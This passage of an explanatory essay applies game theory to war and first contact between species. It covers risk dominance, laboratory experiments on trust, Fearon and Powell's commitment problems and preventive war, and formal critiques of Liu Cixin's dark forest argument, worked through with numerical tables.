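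This is the test for risk dominance. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that under such slight uncertainty, peace can last only if it is risk-dominant, and that more accurate estimates do not change this unless they are perfect. If both sides knew exactly what peace was worth, it could last whenever neither gained by attacking a peaceful opponent. In the original running example, two civilisations that knew all the payoffs could stay at peace, but slight uncertainty would make them fight. With trade, peace is risk-dominant and could last despite the uncertainty.

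Their condition for peace between equals is that the predatory incentive (to attack a peaceful rival) and the preemptive incentive (to attack a rival that is going to attack) add up to less than zero. The table applies this condition to the running example with trade, using invented payoffs for each change in weapons. Peace is worth 9 in every case.

| | Lone attacker | Both attack | Victim | Predatory + preemptive incentive | Does peace last? |
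|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade, original weapons** | 2 | −5 | −10 | −7 + 5 = −2 | Yes |
| **Better weapons for surprise attack** | 5 | −5 | −10 | −4 + 5 = 1 | No |
| **The same, with shelters** | 5 | −5 | −8 | −4 + 3 = −1 | Yes |
| **More guns on both sides** | 1 | −6 | −15 | −8 + 9 = 1 | No |
| **Hugely destructive weapons** | −40 | −50 | −60 | −49 + 10 = −39 | Yes |

Weapons that make a surprise attack more effective undermine peace, and anything that helps a side survive such an attack supports it. Shelters would make no difference if both sides knew all the payoffs, because neither would expect an attack. When the sides are slightly uncertain about the payoffs, shelters matter a great deal, because a side that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first out of fear.

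The last two rows show why Chassang and Padró i Miquel think more weapons can cause wars or prevent them. Extra guns make attacking a peaceful rival less attractive, but they make being caught off guard much worse, and in this example the second effect is larger. Nuclear weapons make even a successful surprise attack a disaster for the attacker. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest this difference is why semi-automatic rifles may have fuelled civil wars in Africa while nuclear weapons helped to prevent a direct war between the superpowers. A weapon that destroyed the victim but left the attacker unharmed would make being caught off guard disastrous without deterring a surprise attack.

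They also find that unequal strength can make rivals less likely to fight out of fear. A much stronger side has little to fear from an attack, and the weaker side would gain little by striking first. But for peace to hold, the weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to make conquest unattractive, which Hume's imaginary creatures could not do.

In Acharya and Ramsay's model, countries have accurate but imperfect information about the advantage of defecting alone, so they are slightly unsure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Yoder and Haynes object that the model lets countries talk but not make gestures that require a sacrifice, so it cannot show that such gestures would fail. Two species light-years apart may only be able to talk for a long time.

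In 2018, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis applied the same Cold War reasoning to first contact, as Dam (2026) notes in *First Attack, Final Offensive*. They considered war the risk-dominant equilibrium and warned that a lack of communication could lead both sides into a Hobbesian trap, a conflict in which each side attacks only because it fears the other will.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether real people reason in these ways. To separate fear from greed, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) compared people who could be attacked with people who could not. Anyone who attacks when they cannot be attacked must have a motive other than self-defence. Yoder and Haynes separated the two motives by paying some players to be peaceful and others to be hostile, and observing how often the peaceful ones failed to cooperate with each other.

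In 18 sessions at Purdue University, 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, played a series of two-round games. At the start of each game, players learned whether they were peaceful or hostile and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and earned 50 cents if they correctly guessed their partner's type. Each session had 24 to 43 games with randomly chosen partners.

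Gestures worked roughly as Kydd had predicted. When the first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated were peaceful, so cooperating was only weak evidence of being peaceful. The share rose to nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were highest, but peaceful players were then much less willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between.

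However, they cooperated much less often than the theory predicted. The experiment covered 18 combinations of stakes and trust, and in 14 of them the model implied that two peaceful players would always cooperate in the second round. When only one player in three was peaceful, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in that round between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, even with middling first-round stakes. Low trust was a serious obstacle in the laboratory, although Kydd had argued that it need not prevent reassurance because the sides can begin with smaller stakes.

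Yoder and Haynes see this as partial support for offensive realists, who believe states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst. They suggest that people may behave this way, though they do not think rational states would.

The game was also fairly forgiving. In the second round, a peaceful player did better to cooperate as long as its partner was more likely than not to cooperate, so the threshold for defecting was one half, compared with 1/6 for striking in the original running example. The players knew the exact payoffs and odds, and they had dozens of chances to practise. It is discouraging that peaceful people did so badly even with these advantages, because two species would have none of them.

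But a game for a few dollars at most is a poor guide to a decision about extermination. A student can defect on a hunch and lose 33 cents, while a government considering whether to destroy another species would presumably deliberate longer. Higher stakes might make people more careful about attacking or more frightened of waiting, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be stronger. Defecting also left the partner unharmed and ready to play the next round, so we can't infer from the results how many people would refuse to kill.

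There is also little reason to expect aliens to share the students' habits. The models apply to any two players that understand their own interests and have the right beliefs about each other, but the experiments show only how humans depart from the models. Another species might trust strangers more readily than we do, or hardly at all. If it knew how often peaceful humans fail to cooperate with each other, it would have some reason to think us more likely to attack.

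## Rivals that grow stronger or change their minds, 1995 to 2017

The students in Yoder and Haynes's experiment often failed to cooperate because they were unsure what their partners wanted. But even two rivals that understood each other perfectly could go to war if one was growing stronger and could not credibly promise how it would use its strength.

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why war is puzzling. War destroys things, so the two sides have less to share afterwards than before. They could have agreed in advance on whatever division the war leads to and kept what the fighting would destroy. One side's expectation of profit is therefore not enough to explain a war, because there must have been a deal that would have left both sides better off.

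### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, less $20). Both sides do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that A would win a war, and let *a* and *b* be the harm the war would do to A and B.

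- A expects *p* − *a* from war, so it prefers any share larger than that.
- B expects 1 − *p* − *b* from war, so it prefers any deal in which A's share is smaller than *p* + *b*.

The bargaining range therefore runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so a deal exists whenever that total is above zero. A stronger side can demand a larger share, but its strength does not narrow the range.

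Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. If two species have plenty of room and want little from each other, even a war that does little damage has high costs by this measure, so there is a wide range of settlements that both would prefer to war. He also assumes that neither side would rather gamble on all or nothing than take a guaranteed half. He thinks few leaders have preferred such gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception.

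### Why rivals miss the bargain

Fearon gives three explanations of why rational rivals might fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. If both sides in the example are sure they would win, each thinks war is worth $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to win the war. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed a Japanese boast, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

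However, learning what a rival wants does not always bring peace. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Another explanation is that the two sides want something they cannot divide, such as the Spanish throne, which France and Prussia quarrelled over before their war of 1870. Fearon doubts that this matters much, because rivals can usually pay each other off or take turns, and Mafia bosses have even used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further, arguing that war over an indivisible prize is itself a kind of lottery, and a destructive one, so both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds. But the loser might refuse to accept the result. If two species that each wanted the other dead drew lots, the loser would have no reason to accept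 its own destruction.

This leaves the commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself to keep a promise that both sides want kept. A large first-strike advantage can create this problem. Suppose that a war costs each side 20 per cent of the prize and that whoever strikes first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Each side can expect 55 per cent of the prize, after costs, by striking first, and no division gives both sides that much. Both would be better off with an even split, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Powell observes that a side that waits gives this advantage to its rival, so waiting works like a sudden shift in power.

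### A rival that is growing

Most preventive wars involve a slower shift. Suppose two sides share something that yields 1 point per period for ever, and each side values every period at 90 per cent of the one before. The whole stream is worth 10 points. A war would destroy a fifth of it for good, and the winner would take the remaining 8 points.

The declining side has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today. The table shows what happens if that chance falls to 30 per cent, or only to 60 per cent, from the next period on.

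| | Chance falls to 0.3 | Chance falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Declining side's value for war now** | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |
| **Rising side's value for war next period** | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 |
| **Most the declining side can keep from then on** | 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 | 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 |
| **Best peace it can count on** | 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 | 1 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.12 |
| **Result** | War | Settlement |

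The rising side would gladly give up the whole of this period's point, because a war now is worth only 1.6 to it. It can also promise to be generous later, but the declining side knows that once the rising side is strong enough to get 5.6 by fighting, it will not accept less. If the declining side's chance of winning will fall to 30 per cent, the best offer it can believe is worth 4.96 to it. Fighting now is worth 6.4, so it fights.

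Both sides would do better if the rising side could bind itself to give up 70 per cent of the prize for ever. The declining side would get 7 instead of 6.4, and the rising side 3 instead of 1.6.

Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with what peace would save. In the left-hand column, the rising side's prospects in a war improve from 1.6 to 5.04 (5.6, discounted by one period), a gain of 3.44. Avoiding war saves only 2 points, too little to compensate the declining side. In the right-hand column the gain is 1.28, so the 2 points are enough. With these numbers, the dividing line is a fall to 50 per cent for the declining side.

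Fearon concludes from this kind of model that the declining side attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. Neither side is eager for war or mistaken about the other.

### Slow shifts

Powell emphasises large, rapid shifts. Krainin (2015) showed that slow shifts can also lead to war if they go on for long enough. Suppose that in the same example the declining side's chance of winning falls from 80 per cent to 65, then to 50, then to 35, where it stays. No single step is large enough to cause a war. But after three periods the rising side will be able to get 5.2 by fighting. Even if the rising side gives up everything until then, peace is worth at most 6.21 to the declining side, less than the 6.4 it can get from war now.

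Patience makes slow shifts in power more dangerous. When one side's chance of winning a war starts at 80 per cent and falls by 2 percentage points a year, neither side has a reason to fight over the decline if both value each year at 90 per cent of the one before. If they value it at 99 per cent, the declining side will fight at once if it expects the decline to last at least 17 years. A civilisation that plans thousands of years ahead might therefore go to war over a trend that a human government would ignore.

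Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If the fall from 80 to 30 per cent in the table were ten periods away, both sides would do better to share the prize until just before the fall, then fight. A long peace between two species is therefore weak evidence that they have solved the problem.

### Rising powers in history

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war". Even if he was right, a list of wars leaves out every shift in power that passed peacefully. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) notes that such shifts have led to war only some of the time, and argues that declining authoritarian leaders usually preferred preventive war while no democracy had ever started one. (The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an obvious candidate for a later exception.)

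The theory is also hard to test. Leaders act on how strong they *expect* a rival to become, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, while statistics record how strong it actually was.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* suggests that governments choose most of the dangerous shifts in power. In the 1980s the West German and Japanese economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but neither country built a nuclear bomb or a powerful military, and the United States never saw them as a threat to its security. Iran was not catching up economically, yet a decision to build a bomb would have transformed its position. This is fairly reassuring, because a government can give up a weapons program more easily than economic growth. It is less reassuring if a species' ordinary technology, such as a fast spaceship, is already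 a weapon.

The First World War shows how hard it is to make a credible promise even when the problem is obvious. Germany and Austria feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Fearon suggests that Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise was not worth proposing because everyone knew that Austria would have to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. He thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

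### Striking before a friend changes its mind

In Fearon's model, the rising side wants the same things throughout but becomes able to get more of them. People who argue for wiping out a peaceful rival usually also worry that, even if the rival is sincere today, it cannot bind its successors, who may want something else.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) separates these two worries. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them, but the distinction applies to any rivals. The power shift problem is that a promise made by a weak party may mean little once that party is strong. The type shift problem is that the party's aims may change, perhaps because different people are in charge. Most models of reassurance, including those in which peaceful states prove themselves by taking risks, assume that a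 player's aims stay fixed. If aims can change, a gesture that proves a rival is peaceful today is much weaker evidence that its grandchildren will be.

The case for extermination depends on the rival becoming both stronger and hostile. We could deter a hostile rival that stayed weak, or defend ourselves against it, and the worst we could expect from a strong rival that stayed friendly would be a harder bargain. In the worked case, the declining side can still keep 4.4 of the 10 points after its chance of winning falls to 30 per cent. Most species would surely rather live with less than risk a war that might wipe them out.

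The case for striking first also requires the rival's overall chance of destroying us to be high enough. Suppose a strike now has a 90 per cent chance of success, and failure would mean our own destruction. If we cared only about surviving, we should strike only if the rival had more than a 10 per cent chance of eventually destroying us. Suppose the rival has a 50 per cent chance of overtaking us, a 20 per cent chance of turning hostile after that, and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if it attacks. Multiplying these gives an 8 per cent chance that it destroys us, so we should wait, even though each of the three steps is plausible.

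The worked case shows what else has to be true:

- **The shift must be large.** The novelist Liu Cixin's "technological explosion", in which a backward civilisation suddenly overtakes an advanced one, would qualify.
- **The shift must last long enough for the rival to use it.** This is a weaker requirement than it sounds. If the declining side's chance of winning fell to 30 per cent for one period and then went back to 80, the rival would be the one about to decline. It could get 5.6 by fighting during that period and at most 4.24 by keeping the peace, so it would fight.
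- **The strike must work, and at a bearable cost.** If war destroyed slightly more than 30 per cent of the prize instead of 20, the two sides could settle even when the chance fell to 30 per cent.
- **The two sides must have no way to slow the shift or share the power it brings.** Otherwise they can remove the reason for fighting without a war.

A defender of the strike has to show that all of these are true at once, not just that minds can change.

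### Descendants, colonies and the rival's point of view

If the mere possibility that a rival species might change its mind justified exterminating it, the same reasoning would justify exterminating many other groups. A human colony around another star would start out friendly, but over a few thousand years its people could become stronger than us, and earlier treaties would not bind them. The same is true of our descendants at home. Parents face a smaller version of this risk, since they know their children will one day be stronger than they are and may not be grateful.

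One reply is that our descendants would share more of our values than aliens would, and that we might not mind if they replaced us. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how likely a particular neighbour is to turn hostile and how bad that would be, which we would have to assess for the aliens as well. Similarity is also poor protection, since humans have often fought wars against each other.

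Colonies also make it harder for a strike to end the danger. If we destroyed the rival and settled its world, we would have a new neighbour that could grow and change. Suppose the rival had a 20 per cent chance of eventually destroying us and the colony would have a 10 per cent chance. The strike would halve the danger, but we would have fought a war and lost everything the old neighbour might have done for us. We could leave the planet empty, but then somebody else might settle it.

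The rival can apply the same argument to us, because we are peaceful today but also cannot commit our successors to peace. In the worked case only one side is declining, so the rising side would rather wait. But two species that are both learning to destroy planets can each become more dangerous to the other, and then both have the same reason to strike. Even a rising rival that would have preferred to wait has to reconsider if it learns that we accept the argument, because it can now expect an attack while it is weak. By taking the argument seriously in public, we would give the rival better evidence of our hostility than we have of its hostility.

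The change-of-mind argument also covers only the case where a friendly rival turns hostile, though relations can also improve. Britain and the United States went to war in 1812 and quarreled seriously over Venezuela in 1895. The United States became much stronger than Britain, and it has been Britain's closest ally for most of the time since.

A rival that turns hostile may become friendly again, but this helps only if it does so before it attacks. Suppose that a friendly generation has a 5 per cent chance of being followed by a hostile one, and that half of all hostile generations are followed by a friendly one. If an attack takes three hostile generations in a row to prepare, only a quarter of hostile periods last long enough. The chance that a friendly generation is followed by such a period is therefore 1.25 per cent. Over hundreds of generations, however, one would still become very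 likely.

Peace with a rival species, like peace between nuclear powers, is likely to last only if the yearly risk of war falls fast enough. Trade, shared institutions and intermingled populations might reduce that risk over time, but nobody knows whether they would do so with aliens.

### Making a promise last

Exchanging hostages is an old way to secure a promise that both sides want kept. In the worked case, the rising side could put something valuable where the declining side can destroy it if the rising side attacks. If the hostage is worth *v*, attacking next period is worth only 5.6 − *v* to the rising side, so the best credible peace for the declining side rises from 4.96 to 4.96 + 0.9*v*. This reaches 6.4, which is enough to prevent the war, when *v* is 1.6, or 16 per cent of the whole prize.

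Patell and Guest discuss a modern version in which a country places assets in escrow and loses them if it breaks its word. They warn that a sum that looks huge today may look trivial once the country has become much richer. A much stronger rival might also rescue its hostages, and hostile successors might not care about them. The best hostages would be ones whose value grows with the rival, such as a large and permanent part of its population living within our reach.

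Paying a large sum does not prove goodwill. Patell and Guest point out that a future aggressor would pay it too, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful state from avoiding a strike while it is weak. They are more interested in "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make a later attack difficult or impossible. If the rival cannot attack, its successors' wishes matter much less, but the rival must also be unable to undo the guarantee. They also discuss guarantees that each generation of AI systems would have to pass on to the next, and warn that the same technique could lock in bad principles forever.

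Exchanging territory or technology in small stages can help, because it avoids a sudden jump in anyone's power. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which territory is a source of strength, so every concession weakens the side that makes it. In this model, the two sides never fight if small concessions change the balance only slightly, but they may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, could change it sharply. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Krainin's result implies that even small steps can be dangerous if they all favour the same side, because they can add up to a large shift.

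Inspection can show whether a rival has begun to build a weapon, which lets the other side wait instead of striking on a forecast. It cannot solve a pure commitment problem, because in such a problem nobody is hiding anything. Inspectors have to establish that known facilities are harmless and that there are no secret ones, and the second task is much harder. Distance also makes inspection less useful. If the rival is ten light-years away, a report takes ten years to arrive, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another twenty to get there. Inspection would then help only against weapons that take more than thirty years to build, unless we kept forces nearby, which would alarm the rival.

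Two sides that cannot trust each other might limit their contact instead. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) models a declining and a rising state that can keep up a costly trade barrier. The barrier does not slow the shift in power, but it leaves the two states less to divide, which can make the declining state less eager to fight. Two species could similarly agree to leave the space between them empty. They would lose the gains from trade, which are a reason not to attack, and an empty region offers little protection against weapons that can travel at nearly the speed of light.

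The most direct remedy is for the rising side to limit its own growth. In the worked case, unlimited growth provokes a war that leaves the rising side with 1.6. If it holds back so that the declining side's chance falls only to 60 per cent, a settlement gives it between 2.88 and 3.6. Fearon thinks this explains the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A species might agree to stop at a certain number of planets or to share its military discoveries as it made them. Such a limit is credible only if breaking it takes a long time and the other side would notice.

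Deterrence uses up resources in every period, while a victorious war might do so only once. Powell shows that this can be a reason for war even when power is not shifting, which was Eisenhower's worry about an endless arms race. If both sides are very patient, at least one will prefer to fight when a war would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they together spend on deterring each other. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of the total and each side spends 6 per cent of it on defence, deterrence is the better choice. If each spends 12 per cent, at least one side would do better to attack.

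## The dark forest argument and its formal versions, 2008 to 2026

The best-known argument for striking first comes from a science fiction novel. In Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*, an alien fleet is travelling from Trisolaris to conquer Earth. Luo Ji, a sociologist, works out that the universe is like a dark forest full of armed hunters, each trying to stay silent. A hunter who finds anyone else, even a helpless infant, can only open fire.

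### Liu's premises

Luo Ji's theory starts from two axioms and adds two further ideas:

1. Survival is the first need of every civilisation.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Two civilisations light-years apart cannot settle whether they can trust each other. Even if both are benevolent, neither can be sure that the other is, or that the other believes it is, and so on. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
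4. A primitive civilisation may suddenly overtake a far more advanced one, so nobody is too weak to be dangerous. This is the technological explosion.

Luo Ji concludes that a civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other it finds. To test the theory, he broadcasts the position of a distant star, and years later something destroys the star. He then saves the Earth by threatening to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would also reveal the Earth's position.

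The last two premises are older fears applied to alien civilisations. The chain of suspicion is the problem of Schelling's householder and burglar, and a technological explosion is a large, rapid shift in power. Liu combines them into a reason to destroy even a neighbour that is weak and friendly.

In Liu Cixin's own plot, the humans and the Trisolarans find each other and live for a time under mutual deterrence. This shows that a civilisation that finds another may have a choice other than attacking it, even if a defender of the argument can call this a special case because it depends on a threat that would kill both sides.

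The destruction of the star also shows how much the theory depends on the weapons. Someone destroyed it from a great distance, on a stranger's word, and was never identified. Strikes in the novel take few resources, work reliably and can't be traced, but the four premises don't imply any of this. If a strike took a lot of resources, it would be a poor response to every faint signal. An unreliable strike might leave a survivor that wanted revenge, and a strike that others could trace might lead them to attack whoever launched it.

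### Survival and finite matter

Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, describes civilisations that satisfy both axioms and still have no need to fight, so the axioms do not imply the conclusion. The civilisations might be able to check each other's intentions, a stronger power might punish treaty-breakers, strikes might almost never succeed, or the two sides might interact so often that each can respond to any bad behaviour. *Dark Forest Theory* is a blog post and not peer-reviewed, but a proof-checking program has verified that its theorems follow from its assumptions. The program cannot confirm that those assumptions describe the universe.

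Ou reads the first axiom very strictly, to mean that a civilisation prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not. This removes most of the value of trade, because no amount of wealth can make up for a slightly higher risk of extinction. But it removes greed as a motive for attack, and it counts against any strike that might provoke fatal retaliation. Ou suggests that some real civilisations would accept a little danger for the sake of knowledge, beauty or moral principle.

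Ou's formal model does not include the second axiom. Ou reasonably thinks that competition for matter probably makes hostility more likely. But scarcity alone gives two civilisations something to divide, and Fearon's argument about bargaining then applies.

Conquest also cannot sustain constant growth for long. At 1 per cent a year, a civilisation doubles in size about every 70 years. If it exterminated a neighbour of its own size and took everything the neighbour owned, it would have enough for only one more doubling. It would run short of matter again 70 years later, after a war that might have destroyed it. Even with no rivals left, it could not keep up that pace for long, because it cannot spread faster than light. Any civilisation that lasts has to learn to live with slower growth, which reduces its need for its neighbours' planets.

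### Suspicion and language

In *A Game of Stars*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Futures*, the philosophers Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) give the third premise a firmer basis than Liu does. Liu worries that a liar and an honest civilisation can send the same message, while they worry that nobody could understand the message at all. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a context. A person can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do, but two civilisations exchanging radio signals share no context, and each reply may take decades.

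Their Cold War game has two players, humanity and one other civilisation, and each can attack or hold back. Because they consider war risk-dominant, they conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival. They also think publishing the location of an alien civilisation would be dangerous, since anyone who knew it could easily send a signal there.

However, Dam quotes them as saying that it "might be premature" to conclude that we ought to strike first. Their caution seems right. Risk dominance depends on the payoffs, which they borrow from two superpowers that had studied each other for years, and nobody knows what the payoffs would be for a species we had only just detected. Jebari and Asker later argued in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024) that finding one neighbour would be a sign of many others and of something that stops them from attacking.

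Some evidence of peaceful intentions needs no translation. A civilisation could send a useful machine instead of a message, or dismantle a weapon in view of its neighbour's telescopes, provided the neighbour could recognise it as a weapon. Ou lists disarmament, gifts and the sharing of technology as possible signals. As in Kydd's models, these signals work only if a hostile civilisation would lose more by sending them than it would gain from being trusted.

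### Could contact go well?

In 2023, news sites reported on Steven J. Firth's *An Assay on the Hobbesian Trap and Axioms of First Contact*, a study in the peer-reviewed journal *Space Policy* that uses Hobbes to argue that first contact could go well. According to Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*, Firth thinks the Hobbesian trap arises because both sides would rather be safe than sorry. He argues that they should pay more attention to what they could gain.

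Firth also thinks we would know a good deal about any aliens we met. They would have evolved under the same physical laws as us, and they would have needed a lot of cooperation to develop advanced technology. If they could cross interstellar space, they would probably have overcome serious social and environmental problems at home. They could see the benefits of cooperation as well as we can. His axioms of first contact are that communication is possible, that we should be cautious but hopeful, and that contact is unlikely to threaten our existence.

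The trap does not require unusual caution, though. In the original running example, a side that maximised its expected payoff would strike once the chance of attack was above 1/6. Firth's argument is better understood as a claim about this threshold and the chance of attack. The threshold is higher if cooperation is worth a lot, and the chance of attack is lower if technological species tend to be cooperative.

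The first of these claims is more convincing than the second. Building the hydrogen bomb took a great deal of cooperation, and a species may cooperate well at home and still be ruthless towards strangers. Treating the claim that contact is probably safe as an axiom is also odd, since the two sides disagree about exactly that. A defender of Liu could add that if survival always comes first, the rewards of contact matter only to the extent that they make survival more likely. That reply works only if aliens do always put survival first.

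### Suspicion and delay

Liu's third premise also depends on light being slow. Two rivals that meet often can keep the peace by punishing each other's attacks, and Ou calculates how long the delay can be before this stops working.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side gets 3 points a round for peace, 4 for striking a rival that waits and −5 if both strike. If each side answers any strike by striking in every later round, peace is the better choice as long as the next round counts for at least one-ninth as much as this one. A civilisation that values each year at 95 per cent of the year before can therefore wait up to 43 years for a reply, which allows a round trip to a rival about 21 light-years away. At 99.9 per cent, the limit is about 1,100 light-years.

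A patient civilisation can therefore keep the peace over enormous distances if the victim of an attack would survive to retaliate. Weapons that leave no survivors are a bigger obstacle to peace than slow messages.

Ou originally claimed that the chain of suspicion always drives fear up to certainty. Ou withdrew the claim in the revised version of September 2026 because it depended on the kind of sum that Schelling rejected in 1958. When all civilisations have the same strike threshold, Ou's result now matches Schelling's, and further layers of suspicion have no effect.

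### Being overtaken

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, the computer scientists Kuusela and Roy (2024) used a simulation to test the fear of being overtaken. Two civilisations advance at different speeds. At each step, one civilisation, chosen at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilisation within reach always destroys it at once, and an attack on a stronger one always fails.

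A civilisation loses 1 point when it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1 points, which mostly represents moral reluctance. At the first level of reasoning, a civilisation assumes the other acts at random. At the second, it assumes the other is a first-level reasoner with its own beliefs.

Kuusela and Roy then asked what a strong civilisation would do if it thought that a weaker one might overtake it:

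| Strong civilisation | How often it attacks |
|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Always |
| **Reluctant, thinks the other acts at random** | More often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
| **Reluctant, thinks the other reasons and is reluctant too** | Never |
| **Reluctant, thinks the other reasons but may be selfish (50 per cent)** | Up to about 23 per cent of the time |

The third row fits badly with the paper's title, because in that case more reasoning prevented the attacks. The strong civilisation worked out that a rival that had overtaken it would gain nothing by attacking, since a weaker neighbour could no longer threaten the rival. Some attacks returned when the strong civilisation was unsure whether the rival was selfish, but only if it was fairly confident that the rival would overtake it. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points either way, so the simulation supports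 the general pattern but not the figure of 23 per cent.

Liu's fourth premise is therefore not enough on its own in this model. The strong side has to fear both that the rival will overtake it and that the rival may not mind killing.

Kuusela and Roy also report that selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe. But when attacking brought the attacker neither loss nor gain, the stronger side seems to have attacked on about half its turns, roughly as one would expect if it were indifferent. Its victim was usually too weak for the stronger side to foresee any danger from it. Once attacking brought a loss, attacks became rare. Most of the war in this universe seems to come from indifference, and very little from fear.

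The model deliberately leaves out delays, failed strikes on weaker targets and revenge, so every strike on a weaker target is reliable and safe, as Liu's argument requires. Even then, a little moral reluctance was enough to prevent most attacks.

### How reliable a strike has to be

Ou's main model allows strikes to fail. Two civilisations have located each other, and each can strike or wait. A strike destroys its target with probability *q*. If it fails, it reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back with the same chance of success. Let *r* be the probability that the other side will strike. The risks of extinction are:

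- Wait: *r* × *q*
- Strike first: (1 − *q*) × *q*

If we ignore the cost of the weapon, striking is safer when *r* is greater than 1 − *q*. As in the earlier examples, we can conclude little about whether to strike from the badness of extinction alone, and a civilisation should not strike at every faint danger unless its weapons are almost certain to work.

Now suppose that one civilisation in ten is hostile and strikes whatever happens.

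| Chance that a strike works | Strike threshold | What peaceful civilisations do |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 70% | Can keep the peace, and peace is risk-dominant |
| **70%** | 30% | Can keep the peace, but war is risk-dominant |
| **95%** | 5% | All strike |

If one in ten civilisations is hostile, the risk-dominant choice changes from peace to war when strikes work more than 45 per cent of the time. Ou proves that if each side is slightly unsure how well strikes work, peaceful civilisations will switch from waiting to striking at about that point.

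These formulas favour striking first because they assume that the strike lands before the rival launches. If both sides could launch before either strike arrived, as in *The Killing Star*, striking would not change the risk from a rival that was also striking, and would add a risk of retaliation from one that was waiting. With the payoffs above, waiting would therefore be at least as safe as striking for any value of *r*. A civilisation can be more confident of striking first if its rival has not found it yet, but such a rival is not about to attack it.

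Kwan Hong Tan's *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game*, a preprint from September 2026, also has two players. According to Dam, one player, the receiver, strikes the other if the probability that the other is hostile is at least C/D. C is most naturally read as the receiver's loss from striking, whether or not the other player is hostile, and D as the loss a strike prevents if the other player is hostile. The receiver then strikes when the expected loss prevented is at least C.

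The original running example has the same form. Striking leaves A 1 point worse off than peace. If B is going to attack, A still loses that point by striking but averts a loss of 6, for a net gain of 5. C/D is therefore 1/6, as before. If the strike worked only 70 per cent of the time, the averted loss would fall to 4.2 points and the threshold would rise to about 24 per cent, before counting any retaliation. Tan writes that "an effective first strike is a necessary strategic component" of a dark forest, making explicit an assumption that Liu left unstated. Tan's model of Liu's argument leaves out any third party that might see the strike.

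### Who fires?

Several civilisations that have found the same planet would each rather another one attacked it, like the species around Hanson's noisy newcomer. The economists Navarro and Pereau (2026) model this as a volunteer's dilemma in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Games*.

Suppose that *N* civilisations choose at the same moment whether to fire. Each of them gains *v* if anyone destroys the planet, and each one that fires pays *c*, which is less than *v*. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each fires with the same probability, *p*, and must do equally well whichever choice it makes:

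- Firing is worth *v* − *c* for certain.
- Waiting is worth *v*, unless none of the other *N* − 1 civilisations fires.

The two are equal when the chance that none of the others fires is exactly *c*/*v*:

(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*v*

The chance that nobody fires at all is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which equals (*c*/*v*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). As *N* grows, the exponent approaches 1, so this chance approaches *c*/*v*. The chance that somebody fires therefore approaches 1 − *c*/*v*. If firing costs a third of what it gains, as in the earlier example, the results are:

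| Number of civilisations | Chance that each one fires | Chance that somebody fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 67.0% |
| Limit | 0% | 66.7% |

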